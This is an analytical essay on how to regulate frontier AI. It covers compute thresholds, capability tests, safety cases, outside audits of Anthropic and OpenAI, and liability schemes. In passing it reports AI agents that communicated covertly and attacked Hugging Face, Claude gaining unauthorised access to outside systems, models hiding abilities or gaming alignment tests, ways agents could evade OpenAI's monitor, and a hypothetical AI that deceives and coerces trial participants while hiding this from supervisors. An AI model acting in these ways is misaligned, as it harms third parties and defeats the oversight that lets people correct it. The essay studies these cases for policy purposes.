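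Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer and makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, such a model would be well below the EU line too. Ansari finds that the main threshold rules ignore the computation a model uses when answering. That computation is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall.

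Adding this computation to the total wouldn't help much. A model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so the 70-billion-parameter model would match its training compute after 45 trillion tokens. A harmless chatbot could pass any threshold this way if it were popular, while a dangerous model that one person used once would stay far below it. Osogami explains that limiting the computation behind each answer has other problems. Agents can store and reuse results, several copies can work on one task, and some agents keep learning as they work. It is often unclear when one answer ends, or even when training ends.

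Training compute is harder to count than it looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs, or the compute another model used to generate training data. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune the model, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. If a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training and 1.8 × 10^24 in fine-tuning, the model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if fine-tuning counts, which gives the developer a reason to argue for the narrower measure.

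Progress also makes a fixed threshold both too broad and too narrow. It becomes too broad because cheaper chips let more models cross it. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling in performance per dollar every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost $7 million after seven years. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028, and the research group Epoch AI expects over 200 by 2030. With that many models covered, regulators could end up spending most of their time on ordinary products.

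Over time, the threshold covers too few models because developers learn to do more with the same compute. If training algorithms keep getting 2.5 times more efficient each year, the rate Bengio and colleagues gave, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about two and a half years. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary products, but it would also exempt more of these efficient models.

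Lawmakers could instead tie the threshold to the largest existing model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates, with wide uncertainty, that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would capture about 15 models a year. An agency could probably handle that many. But the threshold would rise as larger models appeared, so a model could fall outside the law even though it could still help someone make a weapon.

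### Small models and copied ones

ESM3 is a model for designing proteins. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, it fills in the rest, which is useful for making vaccines and treatments. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that it could also make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They judged this from the model's documentation, without running experiments, and acknowledge that other researchers doubt such tools add much to the real danger.

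Under the AI Act, only a general-purpose model can count as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's non-binding criteria for a general-purpose model are more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language. ESM3 generates proteins, so it probably doesn't meet the language criterion. Its reported training compute, 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, is also below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

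Qureshi and colleagues give that figure for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and can be downloaded by anyone. This is probably a mistake, because the figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, much better. With the 771 billion training tokens they report, the usual formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the smallest version and 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest. If the figure is for the largest version, the downloadable one may be below even the 10^23 threshold, and the gap in the law is wider than they say.

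They propose several ways to close it. The Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and then use its existing power to designate a model below the compute threshold. It could drop the language test from its guidelines. Or legislators could amend the Act so that a specialised model can legally count as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose. Lawmakers could also set a lower compute threshold for biology, as a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, did at 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this makes sense, because specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general models, and a low threshold could cover many laboratories. There is also little evidence on whether the danger of these tools rises with compute. Designating particular tools by what they can do seems more promising,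 because there are few enough leading ones for experts to examine.

Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these models was about three months behind the best public closed models. A compute threshold may well cover the original developer, but it does little to regulate what others do with the model after its release. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, so thousands of people can modify a model they could not have trained themselves. Developers can also use a large model's answers to train a much smaller one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model may keep many of the large model's abilities while staying far below the threshold.

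Anderljung and colleagues worried that someone might release a model just under the compute threshold and somebody else might then train it further. They suggested minimal rules on open release for models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute. Such rules would cover more developers before release, when a rule can still make a difference, but they would also burden many whose models are harmless.

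### Testing for the danger itself

Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define covered models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. The definition would cover only models that could do serious harm, whatever their size. The EU's definition already refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with enough compute is presumed to have them, but its developer can rebut that presumption.

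Heim and Koessler agree that capabilities are more closely related to risk than training compute is, but they think tests of capabilities make a poor initial filter. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, and small changes in the wording of a question can greatly alter the result. A company can choose tests its model does badly on, or train the model to do badly. The model may also hide its abilities without being told to. A law that relied on tests would therefore be most likely to miss the models that nobody has tested well.

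Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a bad result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. This would be especially harmful now, when the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about the dangers. The objection is strong against using test results to decide who must test, but much weaker if a developer already has to test for another reason, such as its training compute or size, and the results decide only how strict the later requirements are.

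### Counting an agent's actions

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes to regulate agents by how many actions they take without human intervention. An action might be a web search or a command to another program. Developers would exclude obviously dangerous actions from the start, but a long series of harmless-looking ones could still lead to disaster. Regulators would therefore let an agent take T actions in a row only after seeing good evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. If agents had a long safe record with 100 actions, their developers could let them take 101. Developers would tell the regulator which actions an agent could take, how many it could take before a person stepped in, and what evidence they had that shorter sequences were safe.

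This would cover a small model that becomes dangerous by planning for a long time, which a compute threshold would miss. It would not cover ESM3, or a chatbot that gives a terrorist one very useful answer. Groups of agents are another difficulty. Osogami would count the connected actions of cooperating agents together, but admits having no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. OpenAI's agents found their own way to communicate before they attacked Hugging Face, so their developer might have kept counting each agent's actions separately.

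The rule also looks easy to get around, because the developer helps define what counts as an action. A command that starts a program of ten thousand steps could count as one action. Evidence about slightly shorter sequences can also be misleading. Suppose each action carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster. No test could distinguish the risk of 100 actions from that of 101, yet an agent that took a million actions would cause a disaster about 63% of the time. Regulators would have to limit the total risk, which they could not measure for very rare disasters. Osogami presents the rule as a baseline for further research and accepts that it would slow the development of autonomous agents, which it is partly meant to do.

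### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover companies instead of models. In their example, it would apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general AI systems. They compare this approach with banking, where officials supervise the bank itself because a safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. Officials can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

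The comparison fits AI developers fairly well. A company might fail to stop a spy from stealing its training methods, or might connect a capable agent to a weaker model that knows more about pathogens. Neither danger depends on how much compute went into any one model. A law covering the company would have applied to OpenAI's internal test without officials first deciding which model was to blame or whether it counted as new.

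A company might try to avoid the law by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply, persuasively, that banking and labour law already treat businesses under common control as one, and that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so an attempt would be conspicuous. The bigger weakness is that a company doesn't need to spend $1 billion to build something dangerous. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that sum would pay for the computing in 14 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Staff and experiments cost a lot more, but a frugal developer could still pass the American compute threshold for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, and that they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty, so they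 put more hope in strengthening society's defences.

American legislators have preferred thresholds based on revenue to ones based on research spending. California applies its strictest rules only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue, as Maldonado explains. A draft federal bill would cover only developers with more than $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Revenue is easy to check, but a laboratory funded by investors could train the most capable model in the world without having any. Research spending is the better test, because frontier research is much harder to do without it.

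The next table applies four of these tests to one real model and three invented ones. The small agent is a reasoning model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Developer spends over $1 billion | Acts alone for long periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter chatbot from a small company | No | No | No | No |
| 400-billion-parameter chatbot from a large company | Yes | No | Yes | No |
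| Small agent from the same large company | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ESM3, largest version | No | No | No | No |

A capability test might catch any of the four, but only if the law required someone to run it. The sensible course is to combine the tests. A law could supervise the biggest spenders at the company level, use a compute threshold to find other developers of large models, and list specialised biological tools separately. It would still miss some small or altered models, and for those a legislature would have to rely on better defences and laws about how models are used.

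How many developers and models the law should cover depends on what it requires of them. Heim and Koessler recommend using crude proxies to decide who must meet light requirements, and reserving burdensome ones for developers whose models have shown some sign of danger. If a company only has to tell the government about a planned training run, covering 50 harmless models to find one dangerous one may be worthwhile. If the company needs permission to release a model, covering those 50 harmless models could keep 50 useful products off the market for months.

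## What should developers have to do, and who should check?

The two most complete sets of requirements come from Anderljung and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues. Both groups want safety standards, a regulator that knows what developers are doing, and outside experts to examine the models. They differ over how soon governments should use their strongest powers. Bengio and colleagues also put the burden of proof on developers.

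Anderljung and colleagues would begin with standards. AI researchers, safety and ethics specialists and consumer representatives would write them, developers would try them out, and the government could later make them compulsory. Regulators would learn what developers were doing from disclosures, audits and whistleblowers. Enforcement could start with voluntary certificates. If those weren't enough, an authority could publish the names of companies that broke the standards, fine them or shut them out of the market. The strictest option would be to require a licence to release a model, and perhaps another to develop one. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the most dangerous AI. In 2023 they thought it might burden the developers of existing models too heavily.

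A year later, Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to move faster. They called for national institutions with strong technical staff, the authority to act quickly and far more money than almost any government had planned to provide. These institutions would concentrate on the few most powerful systems and leave small, predictable models and low-risk academic research alone. Bengio and colleagues also asked large companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

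| | Anderljung and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Experts, developers and consumer groups write them; government may make them binding | Government writes them, using the companies' best if-then commitments |
| Information for government | Disclosures, accident reports, audits, whistleblowers | Registration throughout a model's life, incident reports, whistleblowers, monitoring of supercomputers |
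| Outside checks | Experts test the model and review the developer's assessment, above all before release | Auditors work on site with full access from the start of development |
| Proof | Developer assesses the risks and shows that it follows the standards | Developer shows that the risks stay within limits set by government |
| Strongest powers | Fines, exclusion from the market, licences | Licences, limits on autonomy, orders to halt development |

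### One model, from plan to release

Neither group drafted a complete law, but their measures fit together fairly well. Suppose a company called Alder plans to train a model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the European and American thresholds.

Before training, Alder registers the project with the regulator. It trains small versions to predict what the full model will be able to do, assesses the risks, and shows that it can protect the model from theft. If the law required a development licence, the regulator could withhold it until Alder's security was good enough. Anderljung and colleagues point out that in the United States, builders of experimental aircraft already need a special certificate to test them. Most people who keep certain highly dangerous germs must register with the government and accept inspections.

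Anderljung and colleagues also suggest a standard against large jumps in capability. It might forbid developers to use more than, say, five times the compute of the largest model known to be safe. If that model took 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be 5 × 10^26, and Alder's planned run of 3 × 10^26 would be within it. But the standard would have to account for better algorithms. If training had become 2.5 times more efficient since the earlier model was trained, Alder's run would count as 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Alder would have to train a smaller model first.

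Training can take months, so Alder saves copies of the unfinished model and tests them for dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues want outside auditors involved from the start, free to study the model's inner workings and train it further. Alder may have taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training shows what it could do if a thief undid that. If an agent escapes from a test onto the internet, Alder has to report it, and the law protects any employee who tells the regulator if managers hide the incident.

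When training ends, Alder tests what harm the model could do and how reliably it does what people intend. Anderljung and colleagues count an ability as dangerous only if its marginal risk is significant. Outside experts then check Alder's work and run their own tests. They need enough time and access, because a shallow audit could make a dangerous model look safe.

Suppose the model can help develop vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity. Anderljung and colleagues would let Alder release it with safeguards such as customer identity checks, limits on further training and a ban on some uses. If the tests had found no severe risk but left real doubt, Alder would have to watch the model closely for perhaps a year and keep copies away from risky customers. If the model could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture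 by itself, Alder could not release it and should consider deleting it.

After release, Alder repeats a shorter assessment about every three months and before any large update. It has to be able to withdraw the model at short notice, so it can't publish the model for download until doing so seems safe. If a customer finds a technique that makes the model more dangerous, Alder has to reassess the model and may have to tighten the safeguards. If Alder hides the discovery, it could face a fine or lose its licence. Bengio and colleagues would also make Alder liable if its safety claims turned out to be false.

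Anderljung and colleagues consider a development licence partly because internal use blurs the line between development and deployment. After the attack on Hugging Face, it seems sensible to require the main tests before a company's own staff start using a model widely.

### Who has to prove what?

Under many laws, a company may sell a product unless officials find something wrong with it. Bengio and colleagues think this is too risky for powerful AI because current tests can easily miss dangers.

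Suppose auditors send Alder's model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. They haven't shown that the model is unsafe, but the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3% (with 95% confidence). At that rate, the model could help criminals about 300 times if they sent 100,000 such requests. This estimate assumes that the criminals' requests would resemble the auditors', and criminals would look for ones that didn't. Alder could release the model if officials had to prove it was dangerous, but if Alder had to prove it was safe, it would need to show why 300 failures would be tolerable or give another reason for confidence, such as a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers.

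Developers would have to write a safety case, a structured document that argues from evidence that a system's risks are within set limits. It identifies the hazards, explains how the developer will control them, and makes claims that someone else could prove false. Companies already write safety cases for aircraft, medical devices and military software. The government would set the limits, employ experts and auditors to look for weaknesses in the argument, and run its own tests. Bengio and colleagues think people who disagree about AI's future could all accept this requirement, since it is easier to show that a system is safe when it can't do very much.

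Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is something like a voluntary safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models notice they are in a test more often than Anthropic believes, and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. However, several of the claims are only that something is "somewhat likely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it is hard to see what observation would disprove such a claim.

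In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases when companies don't make standardised claims about risk and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test simply because its training taught it to pass such tests.

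If Cotra is right, the burden of proof matters even more. A regulator that accepted weak safety cases would be approving models because their documents were well written, but one that demanded strong proof might have to reject every sufficiently capable model, which would amount to a halt. Bengio and colleagues probably wouldn't object to a halt for systems that could escape human control. But legislators who vote to require safety cases should know that nobody may yet be able to write an adequate one for the most advanced systems.

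### Broad principles or detailed rules?

Lawmakers also have to decide how specific the requirements should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing them. A principle might require only that frontier AI systems be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Developers can more easily tell whether they have complied with a rule, and officials can enforce it more easily and cheaply. But a company may follow a rule without making its model any safer, and rules can quickly become outdated, while principles adapt better to new circumstances.

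Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and independent experts closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's staff. The law should probably become more detailed as people learn what works. Some requirements could be specific from the start. For instance, a legislature could tell Alder exactly when to report an accident but let it work out how best to keep its agents under control.

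Schuett and colleagues base this advice on several assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are still new. Developers are in the best position to improve those practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators have little expertise or information, though they are better at judging a company's methods than at writing detailed rules. Developers can also cope with some legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that someone who disputes these assumptions might reasonably want more rules.

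Two of the assumptions are in tension. If developers know most about safety but have the wrong incentives, a vague principle lets them choose whatever is cheapest and call it safe. The proposal then depends entirely on supervision. Passing the principles is easier than hiring the supervisors, and a government that did only the first might have done better with a few crude rules that an ordinary inspector could enforce.

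### What do experts favour?

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures that developers could take would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The experts specialised in AI safety or in one of these four areas. The next table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

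| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of how companies test | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

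At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. This strongly supports much of what Anderljung and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues want, but the survey asked the experts to assume that the law required the measures, companies carried them out well and competent regulators supervised them. These are the assumptions critics of regulation doubt most. Only 7.9% of the experts, about six people, came from industry.

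Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) got a much gloomier answer in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for RAND, an American research institute. They used the Delphi method, in which experts can revise their opinions over several rounds. The 24 experts, all based in the United States, judged how desirable and feasible 11 types of legal and policy measure were, over three rounds in January and February 2025. They were not very optimistic about most of the measures, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. They saw the least promise in mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what, and the most in voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks.

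The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions. Uuk and colleagues asked what would work if a competent state required it, while RAND asked what was desirable and feasible in the United States. An engineer can believe that an audit would find dangerous flaws and also that Congress will never require one, or that officials would do it badly. In an earlier survey of 51 experts, cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 98% at least somewhat agreed that leading AI developers should commission outside audits, but the question was about good practice rather than a legal duty.

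Politics can't explain the whole difference, because RAND's experts were also unsure that most of the measures were desirable. With 24 participants, the choice of experts could easily have affected the ranking. But both groups put disclosure at or near the top, so the case for reporting duties depends less on how the researchers framed their questions.

RAND published the study in March 2026 but had gathered the opinions over a year earlier, and much has happened since. Curl and Rozenshtein count over 1,200 AI bills introduced in American states in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, though these covered subjects as varied as deepfakes and rogue AI. That fits the expectation in the RAND study that progress might come from the states and from voluntary measures. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), AI companies have also pledged in the White House Accord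 on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The break-in at Hugging Face came about a year and a half after the experts gave their answers and may have changed some of their minds about compulsory audits.

### Does outside checking work?

The best evidence comes from companies that have voluntarily let outsiders in. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published their assessment of Anthropic's models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, together with an internal review and one by METR. When METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's next report, from February 2026, it found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had since appeared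 that the model couldn't do such research by itself.

In October 2026, METR reached a similar verdict on the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a useful warning for regulators, because models' abilities may soon improve, and a conclusion that depends on their limits will then no longer hold. But the review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

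A second exercise went much deeper. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks that Rein, who works at METR, and Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, spent at OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own agents. They had access to internal code and documents, interviewed about a dozen staff, and wrote a 61-page report for the company. They found several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimate that the system could cover 75% to 94% of the activity of agents using OpenAI's strongest models. When Rein and Kaufman began, the system didn't cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

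This was a serious gap, and it illustrates the choice between principles and rules. If the law had said only that developers should monitor their agents, OpenAI could have argued that it was complying. A rule that explicitly covered training runs would have settled the matter, but someone would have had to think of it first. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as it explains in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). It also says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards. Constantin notes that nobody outside the company has confirmed the repairs. A regulator would presumably check them.

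Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material for METR's review, it found a fourth case in records that its first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A duty to report incidents would not by itself have revealed the fourth case, because Anthropic didn't know about it.

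Outside checks have found real faults and led to repairs. Nobody has shown that they would find every important fault, or that they would work at a company that didn't want to cooperate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which chose to take part.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company, because it has too few staff and all its authority over Anthropic depends on Anthropic's permission. METR shares a building with some AI company staff, and it discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges doubts that those employees would satisfy the independence rules that accountants have to follow. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access to its systems as its own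 staff have, and said METR would publish its results. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment.

METR's record shows that friendly reviewers can be critical, so Gyges's first answer is too strong. But the complaint about authority is correct, and it supports legislation. A law could give auditors a right of access that the company can't withdraw, and require them to return to check that problems have been fixed. It could also let the regulator read what the public can't. Public reports would still omit some evidence because it could help criminals or rival developers.

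Auditors with that much access would need very good security. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but considers both incidents near misses. If the auditors Bengio and colleagues propose could study every leading model from the inside, a spy might find it easier to break into an auditor than into the developers.

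### Capture, weak regulators and cost

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Neel Guha and colleagues, examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. Anderljung and colleagues also take these worries seriously, and discuss several ways their own proposal could go wrong.

One risk is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Officials need to understand the most advanced AI, and most people who understand it work for the companies that make it. Licensing could also protect companies that already have a licence from new competitors. Anderljung and colleagues suggest involving many interest groups in rule-making, relying on independent experts, rotating officials between posts, and making them wait before they take jobs with companies they have regulated. These precautions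 are reasonable, but a compulsory wait may put off some of the specialists the regulator most needs.

Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill, which safety advocates criticised, is a recent test of how much influence a company might have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it would override so much state law that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Amodei replied to one critic that Anthropic had helped California to pass SB 53 and had wanted a stronger version. Both can be true, because a company may sincerely want regulation and still prefer the kind it finds least burdensome. Legislators should therefore look at what a draft would make the company that wrote it do differently.

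Weak state capacity looks more manageable, at least in the number of people needed. A government would need only about 60 people to place six, as many as METR has at Anthropic, in each of the ten or so companies at the American frontier. But they would have to be good enough to find what the companies' own staff had missed, and AI companies can pay such people far more than most governments do. Safety cases would make the work somewhat easier, because finding a hole in an argument takes less work than investigating a model from scratch, but officials would still need enough expertise to follow the argument.

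Compliance would also cost money, and a fixed cost is hardest on small developers. Suppose the assessments, audits and paperwork cost $7 million per model. That would add 10% to the cost of a $70 million training run but only 0.7% to a $1 billion run. Anderljung and colleagues propose subsidies for smaller organisations and want to limit the rules to a small group of models. They tentatively think the rules could help small companies that build products on those models, because the original developer would already have dealt with the worst dangers.

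Delay might hurt a company more than paying for the audits, since a company that waits three months for approval could lose its lead. Strict rules could also drive developers abroad. Anderljung and colleagues reply that a country can apply its rules to any model that people there use, wherever the developer is, and that companies will usually comply to keep their customers. This reply works for products sold in a large market, but not for a developer that moves its laboratory to a country with weaker rules and runs its most dangerous models only for its own staff.

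## Could liability and insurance do the work instead?

A government that can't hire enough inspectors could rely more on courts and insurers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability America's default way of governing frontier AI, since it almost certainly covers some of the harm developers might cause even if no legislature acts. Weil wants much stronger liability, so that developers expect to pay for all the harm they might cause.

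Ordinary negligence law falls well short of that, partly because victims have to prove carelessness. Suppose a developer skips a safety test and its model later gives dangerous medical advice. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the patient must show both that the developer skipped the test and that running it would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back, which is hard when even the engineers don't fully understand the system. And a developer that follows established safety practice is usually not negligent, even if that practice isn't good enough.

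The other weakness is that a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it couldn't pay the damages a court would award. In an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil puts the largest insurance policies at around $10 billion, which would cover 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. A company with $20 billion would lose all of it in an accident that killed 2,000 people, and would lose no more if the accident killed a million. It therefore has no financial reason to make the larger accident less likely than the smaller one.

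### Charging the small accident for the large one

Weil proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals, and Weil puts frontier AI in the same class in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*.

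Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 for the harm suffered.

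The general formula is in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or deploying the system. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is the total expected harm of the kind a company can pay for. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of that measure over all harms a company can pay for. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

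The last fraction makes punitive awards larger for the most revealing accidents. Suppose a company's models cause two equally serious injuries, one by deceiving a supervisor and the other by getting a drug dose wrong. If EP is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the dosing error, the punitive award for the first injury is five times as large.

In a simplified example of how big the awards could get, an activity has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, which the company could pay for. It also has a 0.01% chance of killing a million people, a loss of $10 trillion that nobody could pay for.

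expected harm = (1% × $1 billion) + (0.01% × $10 trillion) = $1.01 billion

The company will pay only after the smaller accident, which has a 1% chance of happening. For its expected payment to equal the expected harm, the award in that case must be:

$1.01 billion ÷ 1% = $101 billion

Of this, $1 billion compensates the victims and $100 billion is punitive. Weil's formula gives the same punitive award if N is $1 billion, CP is $1 billion, CT is $10 million and the two elasticities are equal.

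The clinical trial example doesn't divide the expected loss by the chance of the smaller accident. A $2 billion award for a $2 billion expected loss is right only if the participants were certain to be harmed. If the chance was one in ten, the punitive damages should total $20 billion. Weil's definitions are unclear on this point. CT is supposed to be expected harm, but Weil also suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. In the simplified example, that estimate would cut the punitive award from $100 billion to $1 billion, and the developer would expect to pay only a hundredth of what its catastrophic risk costs other people.

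Yet the correct award brings back the problem it was meant to solve, because a bill of $101 billion is ten times as large as the largest insurance policies and would bankrupt many companies. The next table shows what happens to a company with $20 billion as the smaller accident becomes less likely while the catastrophic risk stays the same.

| Chance of the $1 billion accident | Award needed | What the company can pay | Expected payment | Expected harm |
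|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11 billion | $11 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 1% | $101 billion | $20 billion | $200 million | $1.01 billion |
| 0.1% | $1,001 billion | $20 billion | $20 million | $1.001 billion |

The scheme works well in the first row, where smaller accidents are common. In the second row, the company has reason to spend only about $200 million to prevent about $1 billion in expected harm.

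Compulsory insurance could close this gap if insurers sold enough of it. An insurer that had to cover the $101 billion award would charge a premium of at least $1.01 billion, which the developer would pay before any accident. Weil's original paper treated harms of up to $1 trillion as insurable, far more than insurers now cover. In the interview, Weil suggests that courts start with a low limit and raise it for any company that shows it has bought more cover.

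### What if no small accident comes first?

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that the scheme fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to give a warning. Smaller accidents seem fairly common when AI agents pursue the wrong goal, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Such accidents may be much rarer in biological terrorism, since someone who gets a model's help with a deadly virus has no reason to release a mild one first. An AI system that could hide its goals until it was powerful enough to resist correction wouldn't give a warning either. Punitive damages would therefore be least effective against some of Bengio and colleagues' main concerns.

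Developers might also spend their money on preventing small, embarrassing accidents and leave the catastrophic risk alone. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could have this effect and relies on the formula to prevent it. If a developer halves the chance of the smaller accident from 1% to 0.5% without making a catastrophe less likely, the punitive award doubles to $200 billion. The expected punitive payment is still $1 billion, so the developer saves nothing on punitive damages. But Weil acknowledges that a developer that eliminates the smaller accidents pays no punitive damages. A company that already couldn't pay $100 billion gains even from halving the chance of these accidents, because doubling the award doesn't increase what it can pay.

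Juries would have to estimate N. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, test whether it is capable of each, and estimate how likely it would be to do so. The sum of these estimates would be a minimum, because nobody can think of every way a catastrophe could happen. Each side would bring its own experts. If they disagreed as much as the superforecasters and AI experts did about extinction, one side's experts might tell the jury to award $100 billion and the other's $800 billion.

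Weil isn't very worried about juries setting the wrong award, because a developer responds to the award it expects, and random errors should cancel out. But bankruptcy limits what a company can pay, so random errors would reduce the average payment even if juries were right on average. An award ten times too low saves the company money, while one ten times too high costs it nothing more once it is bankrupt.

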